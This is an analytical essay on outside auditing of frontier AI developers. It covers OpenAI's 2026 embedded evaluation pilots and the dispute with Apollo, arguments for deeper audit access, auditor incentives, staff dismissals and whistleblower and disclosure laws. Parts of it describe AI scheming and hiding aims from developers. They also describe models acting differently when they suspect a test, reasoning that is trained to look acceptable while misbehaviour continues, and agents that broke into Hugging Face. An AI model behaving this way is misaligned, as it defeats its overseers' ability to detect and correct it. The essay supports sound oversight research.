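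- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is to spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the work starts in early December, and both sides intend a fuller assessment in early 2027.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, is to help monitor and debug training runs.

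Goodfire's task is the least like an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz welcomes the help but thinks it looks much like contract work.

The table compares the terms for Apollo and Transluce with those of three earlier engagements. A dash marks payment terms that are unconfirmed.

| Engagement | What evaluators could see | Payment | Who approves the text | What the company can withhold | Can evaluators say so? |
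|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 tests by METR and others, 2025 | Early versions of the model and some test results; for several evaluators, its chain of thought | OpenAI offers it to all; some decline | OpenAI | Confidential information | With OpenAI's approval |
| METR's gpt-oss review, 2025 | Draft paper, description of training data, test transcripts | OpenAI offers it to all; some decline | OpenAI | Confidential information, including drafts | With OpenAI's approval; METR described one edit |
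| METR's four-company pilot, 2026 | Top internal models, chains of thought, non-public company information | — | METR; companies approve only the use of their own information | Its own non-public information, or its whole contribution by leaving | Yes for redactions; exits are silent |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training records, test results, monitoring records and staff, as announced | — | Apollo, after OpenAI's redaction requests | Confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable | Yes |
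| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | A handful of models, chains of thought, selected tests, safety documents | None; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | Transluce, after OpenAI's redaction requests | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Yes, including refused requests for access |

The later terms let evaluators explain more about what is missing. OpenAI can still redact the evidence behind one of Apollo's conclusions, but readers would then see only the conclusion and an explanation of how the redaction affects it. Transluce plans to report every request for further access, whether OpenAI grants it, and how any refusal affects its conclusions. OpenAI reviews and approves the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest.

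The bar on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to work around. Transluce will study at least one such model but can publish results only about released ones. Apollo argues for embedding because some of the most severe risks may arise while a model is still internal, so this rule keeps the public from learning about a period when outside information is especially scarce. As with OpenAI's 2025 terms, a result bad enough to prevent a model's release could stay out of the public report because the model was never released.

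Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that sits outside OpenAI's management. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the committee. The committee could press OpenAI to fix a problem, but the announced terms do not require it to publish the finding or its response.

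### What evaluators can do with what employees tell them

Employees can explain a confusing record or mention a test that an evaluator would not have known to ask about. Under Apollo's agreement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, the evaluators can publish information from such a conversation only if they establish it independently or OpenAI provides an *attestation*. An attestation is a developer's formal statement that something is true, offered in place of direct evidence.

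Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI stopped a safety test early. If Apollo can see the test log, it can report what happened, subject to redaction. If it can't, it has to ask OpenAI to attest to what happened. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot publish the engineer's account.

The rule has some value. The engineer may have misunderstood what happened, and anyone who later finds the log can check the company's formal statement against it. Readers also learn more from a refusal they know about than from an omission they never notice. But OpenAI could refuse because the engineer was wrong, because the information is a real secret, or because the truth is embarrassing, and readers may not be able to tell which. A request for attestation could also reveal which employee spoke to the evaluators, especially if few people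 knew about the test.

OpenAI also decides in advance which employees Apollo may speak to freely. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee outside that group therefore cannot use this channel to tell Apollo about a problem without OpenAI's knowledge.

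### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Critics said these terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where they could have read staff discussions. Tomek Korbak, the evaluators' former contact, whom OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

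OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can ask the company for statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to "some of the most sensitive tools and models" at OpenAI.

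Both descriptions could be accurate, since limited access can still include sensitive material. But the pilots do not fulfil the September promise. Transluce, which has an incentive to stay on good terms with OpenAI, states that its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI may still keep the promise later. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots as a voluntary step with credible partners, but notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

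Apollo had set out its own conditions before the pilots began. Apollo Research, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. It warned that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight in the company's decisions. OpenAI adopted the claim-based approach for Apollo's pilot, which is to assess four claims:

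- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

In early December, the two organisations disagreed about how much Apollo could see. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering only "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reported OpenAI's response on 5 December. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were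 intending on giving Apollo" and objected to an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued.

In its announcement, OpenAI had promised access to "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" for the opening stage of Apollo's work, along with monitoring records and relevant staff. If Meinke's description is right, OpenAI is offering less than that. But the word "selected" lets OpenAI choose which models and checkpoints to share, and Chen's reference to "initial access" suggests that more could follow. Outsiders would need to see the agreement and Apollo's access requests to judge who is right.

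The scope matters because the four claims are broad. To conclude that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, Apollo would need evidence from that use, and no amount of training data from one model could provide it. In a memo that Faisal quotes, Nightingale likewise judged the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

### Why evaluators need to describe their own limits

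Apollo Research's agreement lets it publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. Without these explanations, readers could mistake a narrow search that found nothing for a thorough one.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's training encourages its models to subvert their developers. An evaluator with broad access would find such a problem 80% of the time, while one who could see only part of one model's training would find it 20% of the time. Neither ever raises a false alarm. The reader should lower the estimate to 8% if the evaluator with broad access finds nothing, but only to 26% if the evaluator with narrow access finds nothing. Both evaluators could truthfully write "we found no evidence of a problem", so a reader who did not know the access was narrow could underestimate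 the risk by a factor of three.

Evaluators' right to describe limits on their access also gives the developer a reason to grant more access, since a refusal will appear in the report. Under OpenAI's 2025 excerpts, by contrast, an evaluator had no guarantee that it could publish even the agreement's terms.

An evaluator that describes its own limits may still leave out an awkward one, particularly if it hopes to work with the developer again. Transluce plans to document its conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. A developer could still impose poor conditions, but when evaluators report against a common standard, readers can more easily spot those conditions, notice missing answers, and compare engagements.

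Even a candid evaluator can describe only the limits it knows about. The assessors at OpenAI can tell readers that they had no access to Slack, but they can't say which conversations there would have changed their conclusions.

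## The arguments over deeper audit access and auditor independence

Evaluators who ask for deeper access are asking a company to show outsiders some of its most valuable secrets. The case for agreeing has four premises:

1. Many important safety claims concern facts that only the developer knows.
2. Outsiders cannot establish those facts by testing the public product.
3. Developers have reasons to report selectively.
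4. Auditors can see the secrets without leaking them.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) made the original argument, which was about testing models. It explains that outsiders who can only put questions to a model see what it does but not why, so they have less reason to be confident that it is safe. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) added that evaluators also need background information and enough time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applied the argument to whole companies, including their security, their internal use of AI and how they make safety decisions.

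### Testing the four premises

Some supporters of outside checks see little need for access to a company's private information. Fathom, a nonprofit that drafts model legislation on AI, wants private verifiers to test products. In Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Fathom compares this testing to a crash test and says it is not an audit of whether a company kept its word. Car buyers can rely on a crash test without reading the manufacturer's records, but a product test does not cover the theft of model weights or a model that a company uses only internally. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

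Models increasingly notice when someone is testing them, which weakens one objection to the second premise, that better public tests might eventually find whatever today's tests miss. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes how Apollo and OpenAI measured the effect of this awareness on OpenAI's o3 by editing its written reasoning. Removing passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who can only send questions to a model cannot run this experiment.

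The objection that auditors may not know what to do with deeper access is harder to answer. Apollo Research is especially worried about *scheming*, in which a model pursues its own goals while hiding its intentions from its developers. In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), Apollo concedes that nobody yet knows how to test for scheming correctly, even with perfect access. Access is necessary for checking some claims, but it may not be enough.

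Developers can answer the third premise by pointing to the damaging results they have published about themselves. Apollo replies that even honest developers investigate faults in training mainly because the faults make their products worse. A model that schemes successfully may cause no visible trouble, so hurried teams have little commercial reason to look for scheming. Apollo intends to sell or supply such assessments itself, but its point about incentives would apply to any developer.

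Two security incidents at METR in 2026 tested the fourth premise. METR (2026) disclosed that in March a thief stole a key to public AI models from a researcher's poorly protected personal server and used about $600,000 of credit over three weeks. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems while a software bug made unpublished evaluation data accessible. METR had accidentally included some output from sensitive models in that data. It found no sign that the attackers had discovered the bug or obtained any non-public data.

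Auditors can also cause harm during tests. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI said that the security company Irregular had misconfigured a test environment, which let a model attack a real website. But developers have made similar mistakes, so keeping auditors out would not remove the danger.

A developer can reduce the risk of leaks by having auditors work on its own machines. Apollo points out that this works well for training data, which is valuable to a rival only in bulk, because the developer can limit how much leaves those machines. It works badly for a design idea that fits in one sentence, since an auditor can remember it. The main protection there is a nondisclosure agreement, which financial auditors and chip factories also rely on when they handle rival companies' secrets.

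Auditors have secrets too, such as test questions that developers must not see in advance. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that any arrangement has to protect both sides' secrets. If an auditor runs its questions on the developer's machines, the developer's secrets are safer but the auditor's are more exposed.

### What each kind of access can rule out

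Charnock and colleagues describe three grades of access to a model. With *black-box* access, an auditor can only send the model questions and read its output, sometimes including its written reasoning. *Grey-box* access adds some of the model's internal calculations, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. With *white-box* access, the auditor can examine all the model's internal workings and train it further. Training records, staff and company documents provide evidence from outside the model.

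| Access | What the auditor can do | What a clean result helps rule out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Try many questions and ways around the safeguards | Dangerous answers that ordinary users could easily obtain | The model may recognise the test or hold back |
| Model internals | Look for concealed knowledge, or retrain the model to bring out an ability | Many hidden abilities, and good behaviour that depends on noticing a test | The tools may misread the model |
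| Training records | Compare earlier versions and inspect the data and rewards | Known kinds of bad behaviour in the training examined | The records may be incomplete |
| Staff and documents | Compare public claims with logs, decisions and interviews | Claims that the company's own records contradict | Staff may not know, or the company may withhold a record |

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview give some idea of what evaluators can learn from access to a model's internals. The possibility of being in a test came up in the model's reasoning 0.8% of the time. Using tools that interpret the model's internal state, Anthropic found signs of unstated suspicion 6.5% of the time. The second figure depends on how well those tools work, but an evaluator who could read only the model's reasoning could not have obtained it.

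The time allowed for testing also matters. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas some outside assessments last more than 20 business days. With more time, evaluators can fix faulty tests and design new ones for the specific model. Better tests can also correct an overestimate of the model's danger, which developers have reason to welcome.

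The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels of access and information. Queries and minimal information might be enough for a small update to an existing model. A significant jump in ability would call for some access to internals and substantial information. Full access would suit a much larger jump, or cases when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation.

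Apollo and the auditing institute AVERI propose that outside evaluators get the same access as the company's own evaluators unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it. This rule would keep up with new testing methods and put the burden of proof on the company. But a developer that never examined its model's internals would not have to let anyone else examine them.

### Evidence that disappears before training ends

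Full access to a model may come too late if auditors get it only after training. Apollo argues that a model could show a worrying aim openly halfway through training and hide it by the end. Developers could cause this by accident. If staff notice alarming statements in a model's reasoning and add training examples with more acceptable reasoning often enough, the model may learn to write nicer reasoning without changing its aims. Google saw a similar effect when it accidentally penalized a model's reasoning. The model discussed fewer shortcuts but took more of them without saying so.

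Apollo therefore wants outsiders to examine the training run itself, in three ways:

- They would test earlier versions of the model, saved during training, to see whether worrying behaviour appeared and then vanished.
- They would inspect the training data and rewards to see whether training encouraged that behaviour.
- They would review a log of what the developer's staff noticed during training and what they changed in response.

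A company could start on the first of these now by running an evaluator's tests on its own saved versions. Apollo thinks the log would be easier to share than training data because it contains fewer secrets. But nobody has established how much corrective training is too much, so an auditor with a complete log might still struggle to tell whether the developer had done anything wrong. The training data is the most sensitive part, and Apollo suggests starting with data from old training runs or from the short stretch between two saved versions that behave differently.

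Apollo is "very uncertain" whether scheming would be easier to spot during training than afterwards. If a model concealed its aims from the start, both approaches would fail. The proposal would let outsiders work while training continued, which addresses the practical complaint that audits hold up a finished product.

### Independent investigations of incidents

METR proposed another use of deep access in July 2026, after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents in which AI agents act against people's intentions. Independent researchers would lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth.

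The investigators would first establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents tried to deceive anyone. They would then look for the cause in training and judge whether the developer's planned remedy would address it. They would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

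An investigator starts from a known incident, whereas an evaluator has to guess where to look. But someone must first notice the incident and class it as serious. At least a week passed between the first signs of trouble and OpenAI's discovery that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. If the company keeps the log and decides which entries are serious, it can also prevent an embarrassing incident from reaching an investigator.

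OpenAI (2026) arranged for METR and Redwood Research to assess the Hugging Face incident and to publish their terms, scope and findings. It described the subject of the assessment as the models' behaviour. A broader investigation could also examine why the company's monitoring took so long to reveal what had happened.

### How much the auditor still takes on trust

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Unlike Charnock's packages, which describe what the developer provides, the AALs describe how much the auditor's conclusion depends on the developer's honesty.

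| Level | What the auditor still takes on trust | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the information the company supplies; the conclusions mostly concern a particular system | The best existing practice, and a proposed starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Fewer of the company's statements, because the auditor sees more non-public evidence and examines the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
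| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2, though the auditor cannot yet exclude serious deception | Not feasible |
| AAL-4 | Very little, because the auditor can rule out deception large enough to change the conclusion | Not feasible |

METR's later pilot with four companies had some features of AAL-2. It covered the companies' internal use of AI and drew on a good deal of non-public information. But the companies supplied that information, and METR could not be sure it included everything important.

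Brundage and colleagues say the two highest levels are out of reach for both technical and organisational reasons. To rule out deception, an auditor has to know that a company's records are complete as well as accurate. An auditor who reads every document the company provides still cannot detect a training run the company left out. Auditors would also need ways to analyse information too sensitive for them to see directly. Charnock and colleagues note that existing tools for this are still inefficient for very large computations, and that some require every party to be online at once. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to begin pilots now, so that the methods are ready if governments or the public need them.

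They also want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Otherwise a company could keep citing a favourable audit after replacing the model or its safeguards.

The proposal has 48 authors, many from organisations that evaluate AI or would gain from a larger market for audits. Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, founded AVERI to promote such audits. Its funders include Fathom, current and former employees of frontier AI companies, and a company that insures AI (Fortune, 2026). These interests are a reason to examine the recommendations carefully, but they don't disprove the gap between what auditors see and what companies claim.

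### The developers' position

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, accepts that outsiders can confirm a developer's results, test a model with their own methods or supply missing expertise. It argues that this work complements internal safety processes but does not replace them, because internal teams know their systems best. It also says that outside assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary" and must first show that they can protect secrets.

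The Forum gives several practical reasons for caution. Repeating all of a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and it may be impossible to repeat them exactly without revealing proprietary methods. Few people understand both advanced AI and a field such as biological weapons. Evaluators' results are hard to compare because they have no shared technical standards. They also have no settled source of funding.

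Even a single kind of test can be expensive. One evaluator told Axios that responsibly testing whether models can exploit unpublished software flaws would require buying information about such flaws. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and rival bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. But METR, another evaluator, raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so its work seems to be limited more by a shortage of experts and access than by money.

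A shortage of experts is a good reason to limit the number of audits, but not what each auditor sees. If only a few people can judge a biological-weapons test, a company wastes their time by giving them half the records and a week to review them. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a dedicated contact at each company, which would reduce the burden on company staff.

The Forum also acknowledges that safeguards may work differently in practice from how a company's documents describe their design, which supports the case for deeper access. Both sides therefore agree that documents do not contain all the evidence, and they disagree mainly about who decides how much of the rest an auditor needs. The Forum leaves the timing and depth of an assessment largely to the developer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen the scope when they find a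 problem.

### Internal audit as a partial substitute

A company that doesn't want outsiders to see its secrets can employ its own auditors. An *internal audit* team checks an organisation's controls and reports directly to the board, rather than to the managers whose work it examines. Banks and listed companies commonly have one. The internal teams that the White House accord requires would do similar work.

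*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of models, of the systems around them, and of the company's decision-making. Audits of models give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at about 110 days, so three models could appear between one annual audit and the next. Security controls and decision rules change more slowly, so they are better suited to regular checks.

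Internal auditors can have deeper and longer access than most outsiders, with less risk of a leak. They could check whether staff followed a release procedure or whether anyone overruled a safety team. But they depend on the company for their careers, and Gomez and colleagues warn that independence is hard to preserve in a fast-moving company led by its founders. Hiring outside specialists to work under an internal chief auditor would help with both expertise and independence.

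The larger limitation of an internal audit is that its findings go to the board and usually not to the public. A good internal audit could make a company safer without giving outsiders any more reason to believe its claims. It would also help an outside auditor, who could check a sample of the internal team's work instead of starting from nothing.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor

An auditor with full access may still have reasons to be lenient. Each way of choosing and paying auditors creates a different conflict of interest.

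| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hiring | The developer | The developer | A strict auditor may lose the next contract |
| Pooled fund | The fund's managers | Developers jointly | Contributors may prefer lenient managers or threaten to leave |
| Licensed private verifiers | Usually the developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Verifiers may compete by being easy to satisfy |
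| Insurers | The insurer | The developer, through premiums | The insurer cares about claims it must pay, not harm beyond them |
| Government inspectors | The government | Taxpayers, or a levy on developers | The government may want the technology for military or economic reasons |

Brundage and colleagues would keep private auditors but restrict how companies deal with them. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable opinion, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. These rules would reduce the conflict of interest that arises when a developer hires its own auditor, but the developer would still be the auditor's customer.

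Under a pooled fund, no auditor's fee would come from the company it examined. Koivula and Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press in 2025 that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring its founding members together and provide the first money. They argued that philanthropy was too unpredictable to support enough assessments. But the Forum belongs to the companies under examination, so the fund would need managers the Forum could not dismiss. A fund alone would also lack the random assignment and repeat measurements of the Gujarat experiment.

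Legislators have shown the most interest in licensed private verifiers. Under these schemes, the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private organisations to check whether developers achieve them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* presents the advantage as having different parties build the system, test it and set the standard. Supporters also expect private verifiers to understand the technology better than a government agency would, and competition to keep their methods up to date.

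In AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the Institute for Law and AI objects that under these schemes developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers who certify them. Verifiers would then compete to offer whatever developers valued, which might be leniency. The danger is greater where certification also protects a developer in court, as under a failed California bill and a new pilot in Connecticut, because the developer has more to gain from an easy pass.

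Licensing gives the government some control, since the government can remove a verifier that approves unsafe systems. But it has to discover the bad approvals first, and a missed risk of catastrophe may leave no evidence until the catastrophe happens. A regulator could assign licensed verifiers to developers instead of letting developers choose them. This would keep the private expertise, though verifiers might then try to please the regulator.

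The Institute for Law and AI would prefer to make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money, so it has a reason to inspect carefully and to charge more for dangerous practices. The Institute compares this with fire insurance, where a company that insures a whole street will consider the danger a fire poses to the neighbours, which a single homeowner may ignore.

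CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives reason to doubt that insurers would know enough to price AI risk sensibly. They currently cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security. Insurers might therefore first need the same deep access as auditors.

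Insurance also works less well for the largest risks. Suppose an accident would cause $100 billion of harm and the policy pays at most $1 billion. An inspection that lowers the annual chance of the accident by one percentage point is worth $1 billion a year to society but only $10 million to the insurer. If the inspection costs $20 million, the insurer has no financial reason to carry it out.

Government inspectors do not need a developer's business, and a law can give them access that a private auditor would have to negotiate. Private auditors can depend on developers for cooperation as well as money. METR, for example, made concessions in its four-company pilot to keep the companies' cooperation. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less need to make concessions.

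Skilled inspectors are hard to find and hard to protect from political pressure. Gomez and colleagues note that American officials see leadership in AI as a matter of national security and economic competition with China. A government with that view may not welcome a finding that its country's leading developer should stop. It could reduce this conflict by giving inspectors fixed terms, requiring them to publish their conclusions, and letting private auditors examine the same evidence.

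## Staff testimony and disclosures required by law

An outside auditor usually sees only what the developer has agreed to show. The developer has less control over what its employees know and what it must disclose by law, though it can influence both.

### What employees know

Employees may have seen how a company decided to respond to a test result, which testing the model can't show. They may know that a manager overruled a safety team, or that the company held a finding for weeks before publishing it. Jan Leike's complaint about computing power at OpenAI, for example, concerned a budget decision that no benchmark could have revealed. Former OpenAI employees also alleged in 2024 that the deployment of GPT-4 in India had broken the company's internal safety procedures. Testing the model could not have settled whether this was true.

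Most employees see only part of a company. One of Kahn's sources never learned how OpenAI meant to measure its 20% pledge. A dismissed employee may have a grievance, and one who still owns shares has a reason to keep quiet. Testimony therefore deserves more weight if the witness lost money by giving it, or identified a record that someone else can check.

Confidentiality duties often keep witnesses from giving the details needed to check their claims. They can also limit what staff publish as part of their jobs. When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he wrote that the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research (Fortune, 2024).

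### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, a stake they had already earned that could be worth millions of dollars. The agreement also barred them from disclosing that it existed. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether former employees who stayed silent were content or had signed it.

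Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's equity and was embarrassed by it. He added that OpenAI had never taken anyone's stake and that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop." Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take vested equity. By signing, Altman approved the documents, but he may not have read the clause. OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former employees from them, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual.

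In June 2024, current and former employees of several AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reprinted. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to give up agreements that bar staff from criticising them over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A company hotline can get a problem fixed, but the company still decides what outsiders learn about it. In the letter from the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, the senators who questioned OpenAI about its computing pledge also asked whom its whistleblower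 channels reported to.

### The dismissals of October 2026

According to Koch, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni two days after the White House accord was signed. The three gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts that NPR quotes in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

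| Researcher | Relevant work | Reason given, by the researcher's account | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job; OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | Talks with other companies about keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring | "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" | He removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and board members and executives knew of the work |
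| Wang | Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | Accessing an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal; she opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter.

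The public record does not show which account is right. OpenAI's statements did not identify the policies, the information or the people who received it. The researchers' letter describes the internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation as "being developed in real time", which is hard to reconcile with "clear policies". But Korbak could have shared something he should not have while doing his job. Wang's case, as she describes it, did not involve METR, so the claim that OpenAI fired people for talking to METR applies to at most two of the three.

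It would help to have dated copies of the policies and evidence of whether OpenAI had tolerated the same conduct from others. METR should have its own copies of its correspondence with Korbak, so it is one of the few possible witnesses outside OpenAI, but it declined to comment.

Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or narrow what evaluators could do. OpenAI kept working with METR and named it an embedded assessor in November, though critics found the assessors' access too narrow.

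OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024 with Leopold Aschenbrenner, who sent its board a memo warning that the company's secrets were poorly protected against espionage. By Aschenbrenner's account, which Mowshowitz summarises in *OpenAI #8*, the personnel department formally warned him over the memo, and he was questioned about his loyalty before he was dismissed. OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. In both disputes, the company holds most of the records that could show its reasons.

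Dismissals can also affect what the remaining staff are willing to say. Suppose ten employees know that a company has hidden a bad result, and each independently has a 5% chance of telling an outsider. The chance that at least one does is 40%. If a colleague's sudden dismissal lowers each person's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one tells an outsider falls to 18%. A justified dismissal has the same effect if staff do not know the reason for it. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

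### Whom whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their superiors or a colleague with the authority to investigate.

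Outside evaluators are not on that list, so even if OpenAI did dismiss Korbak for talking to METR, this part of the law would probably not protect those conversations, though other employment law might. The researchers' letter also describes collaboration with outsiders rather than a report of a violation. Journalists are not on the list either, so the law alone would not have cancelled OpenAI's old exit agreements. It would only have stopped OpenAI from using them to block reports to the authorities.

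If a covered employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway, which forces it to produce its reasons. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who reports through it a monthly update on what they have done about the report. Legislators removed contractors from the protections before passing the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis.

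The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, has similar rules. It also amends the state's general whistleblower law to protect any employee who discloses a violation of the act in good faith, without limiting whom the employee may tell. The amendment could cover a report to an evaluator, but it does not take effect until January 2027. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so staff there must rely on general employment law. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it sometimes protects people who go public.

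### What developers must publish, report and keep

The main duties in the three state laws apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In the EU, the AI Act is binding, while its code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with it. The New York column follows the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

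| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Publish | A safety framework; with each new model, summaries of risk assessments, their results and outsiders' involvement | The same | The same, plus a summary of each audit and a redacted audit report | A summary of training data; under the code, summaries of the framework and model report if needed to manage risk |
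| Report to government | Critical incidents within 15 days; summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months | Critical incidents within 72 hours; the same summaries | Critical incidents within 72 hours; the same summaries | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the code; code signatories also send their framework and model reports |
| Keep | Unredacted versions for five years | The same | The same; the full audit report for five years after the model's deployment ends | Technical documentation, for ten years under the code |
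| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual audit of compliance | Outside evaluation of models under the code, with exceptions |
| Power to inspect | None in the act | None in the act | None in the act | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

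All three states also forbid a developer from violating its own framework. The developer may revise the framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

The duty to report incidents is narrow enough that a developer could have a serious break-in it did not have to report under these laws. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An incident with no such harm counts only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

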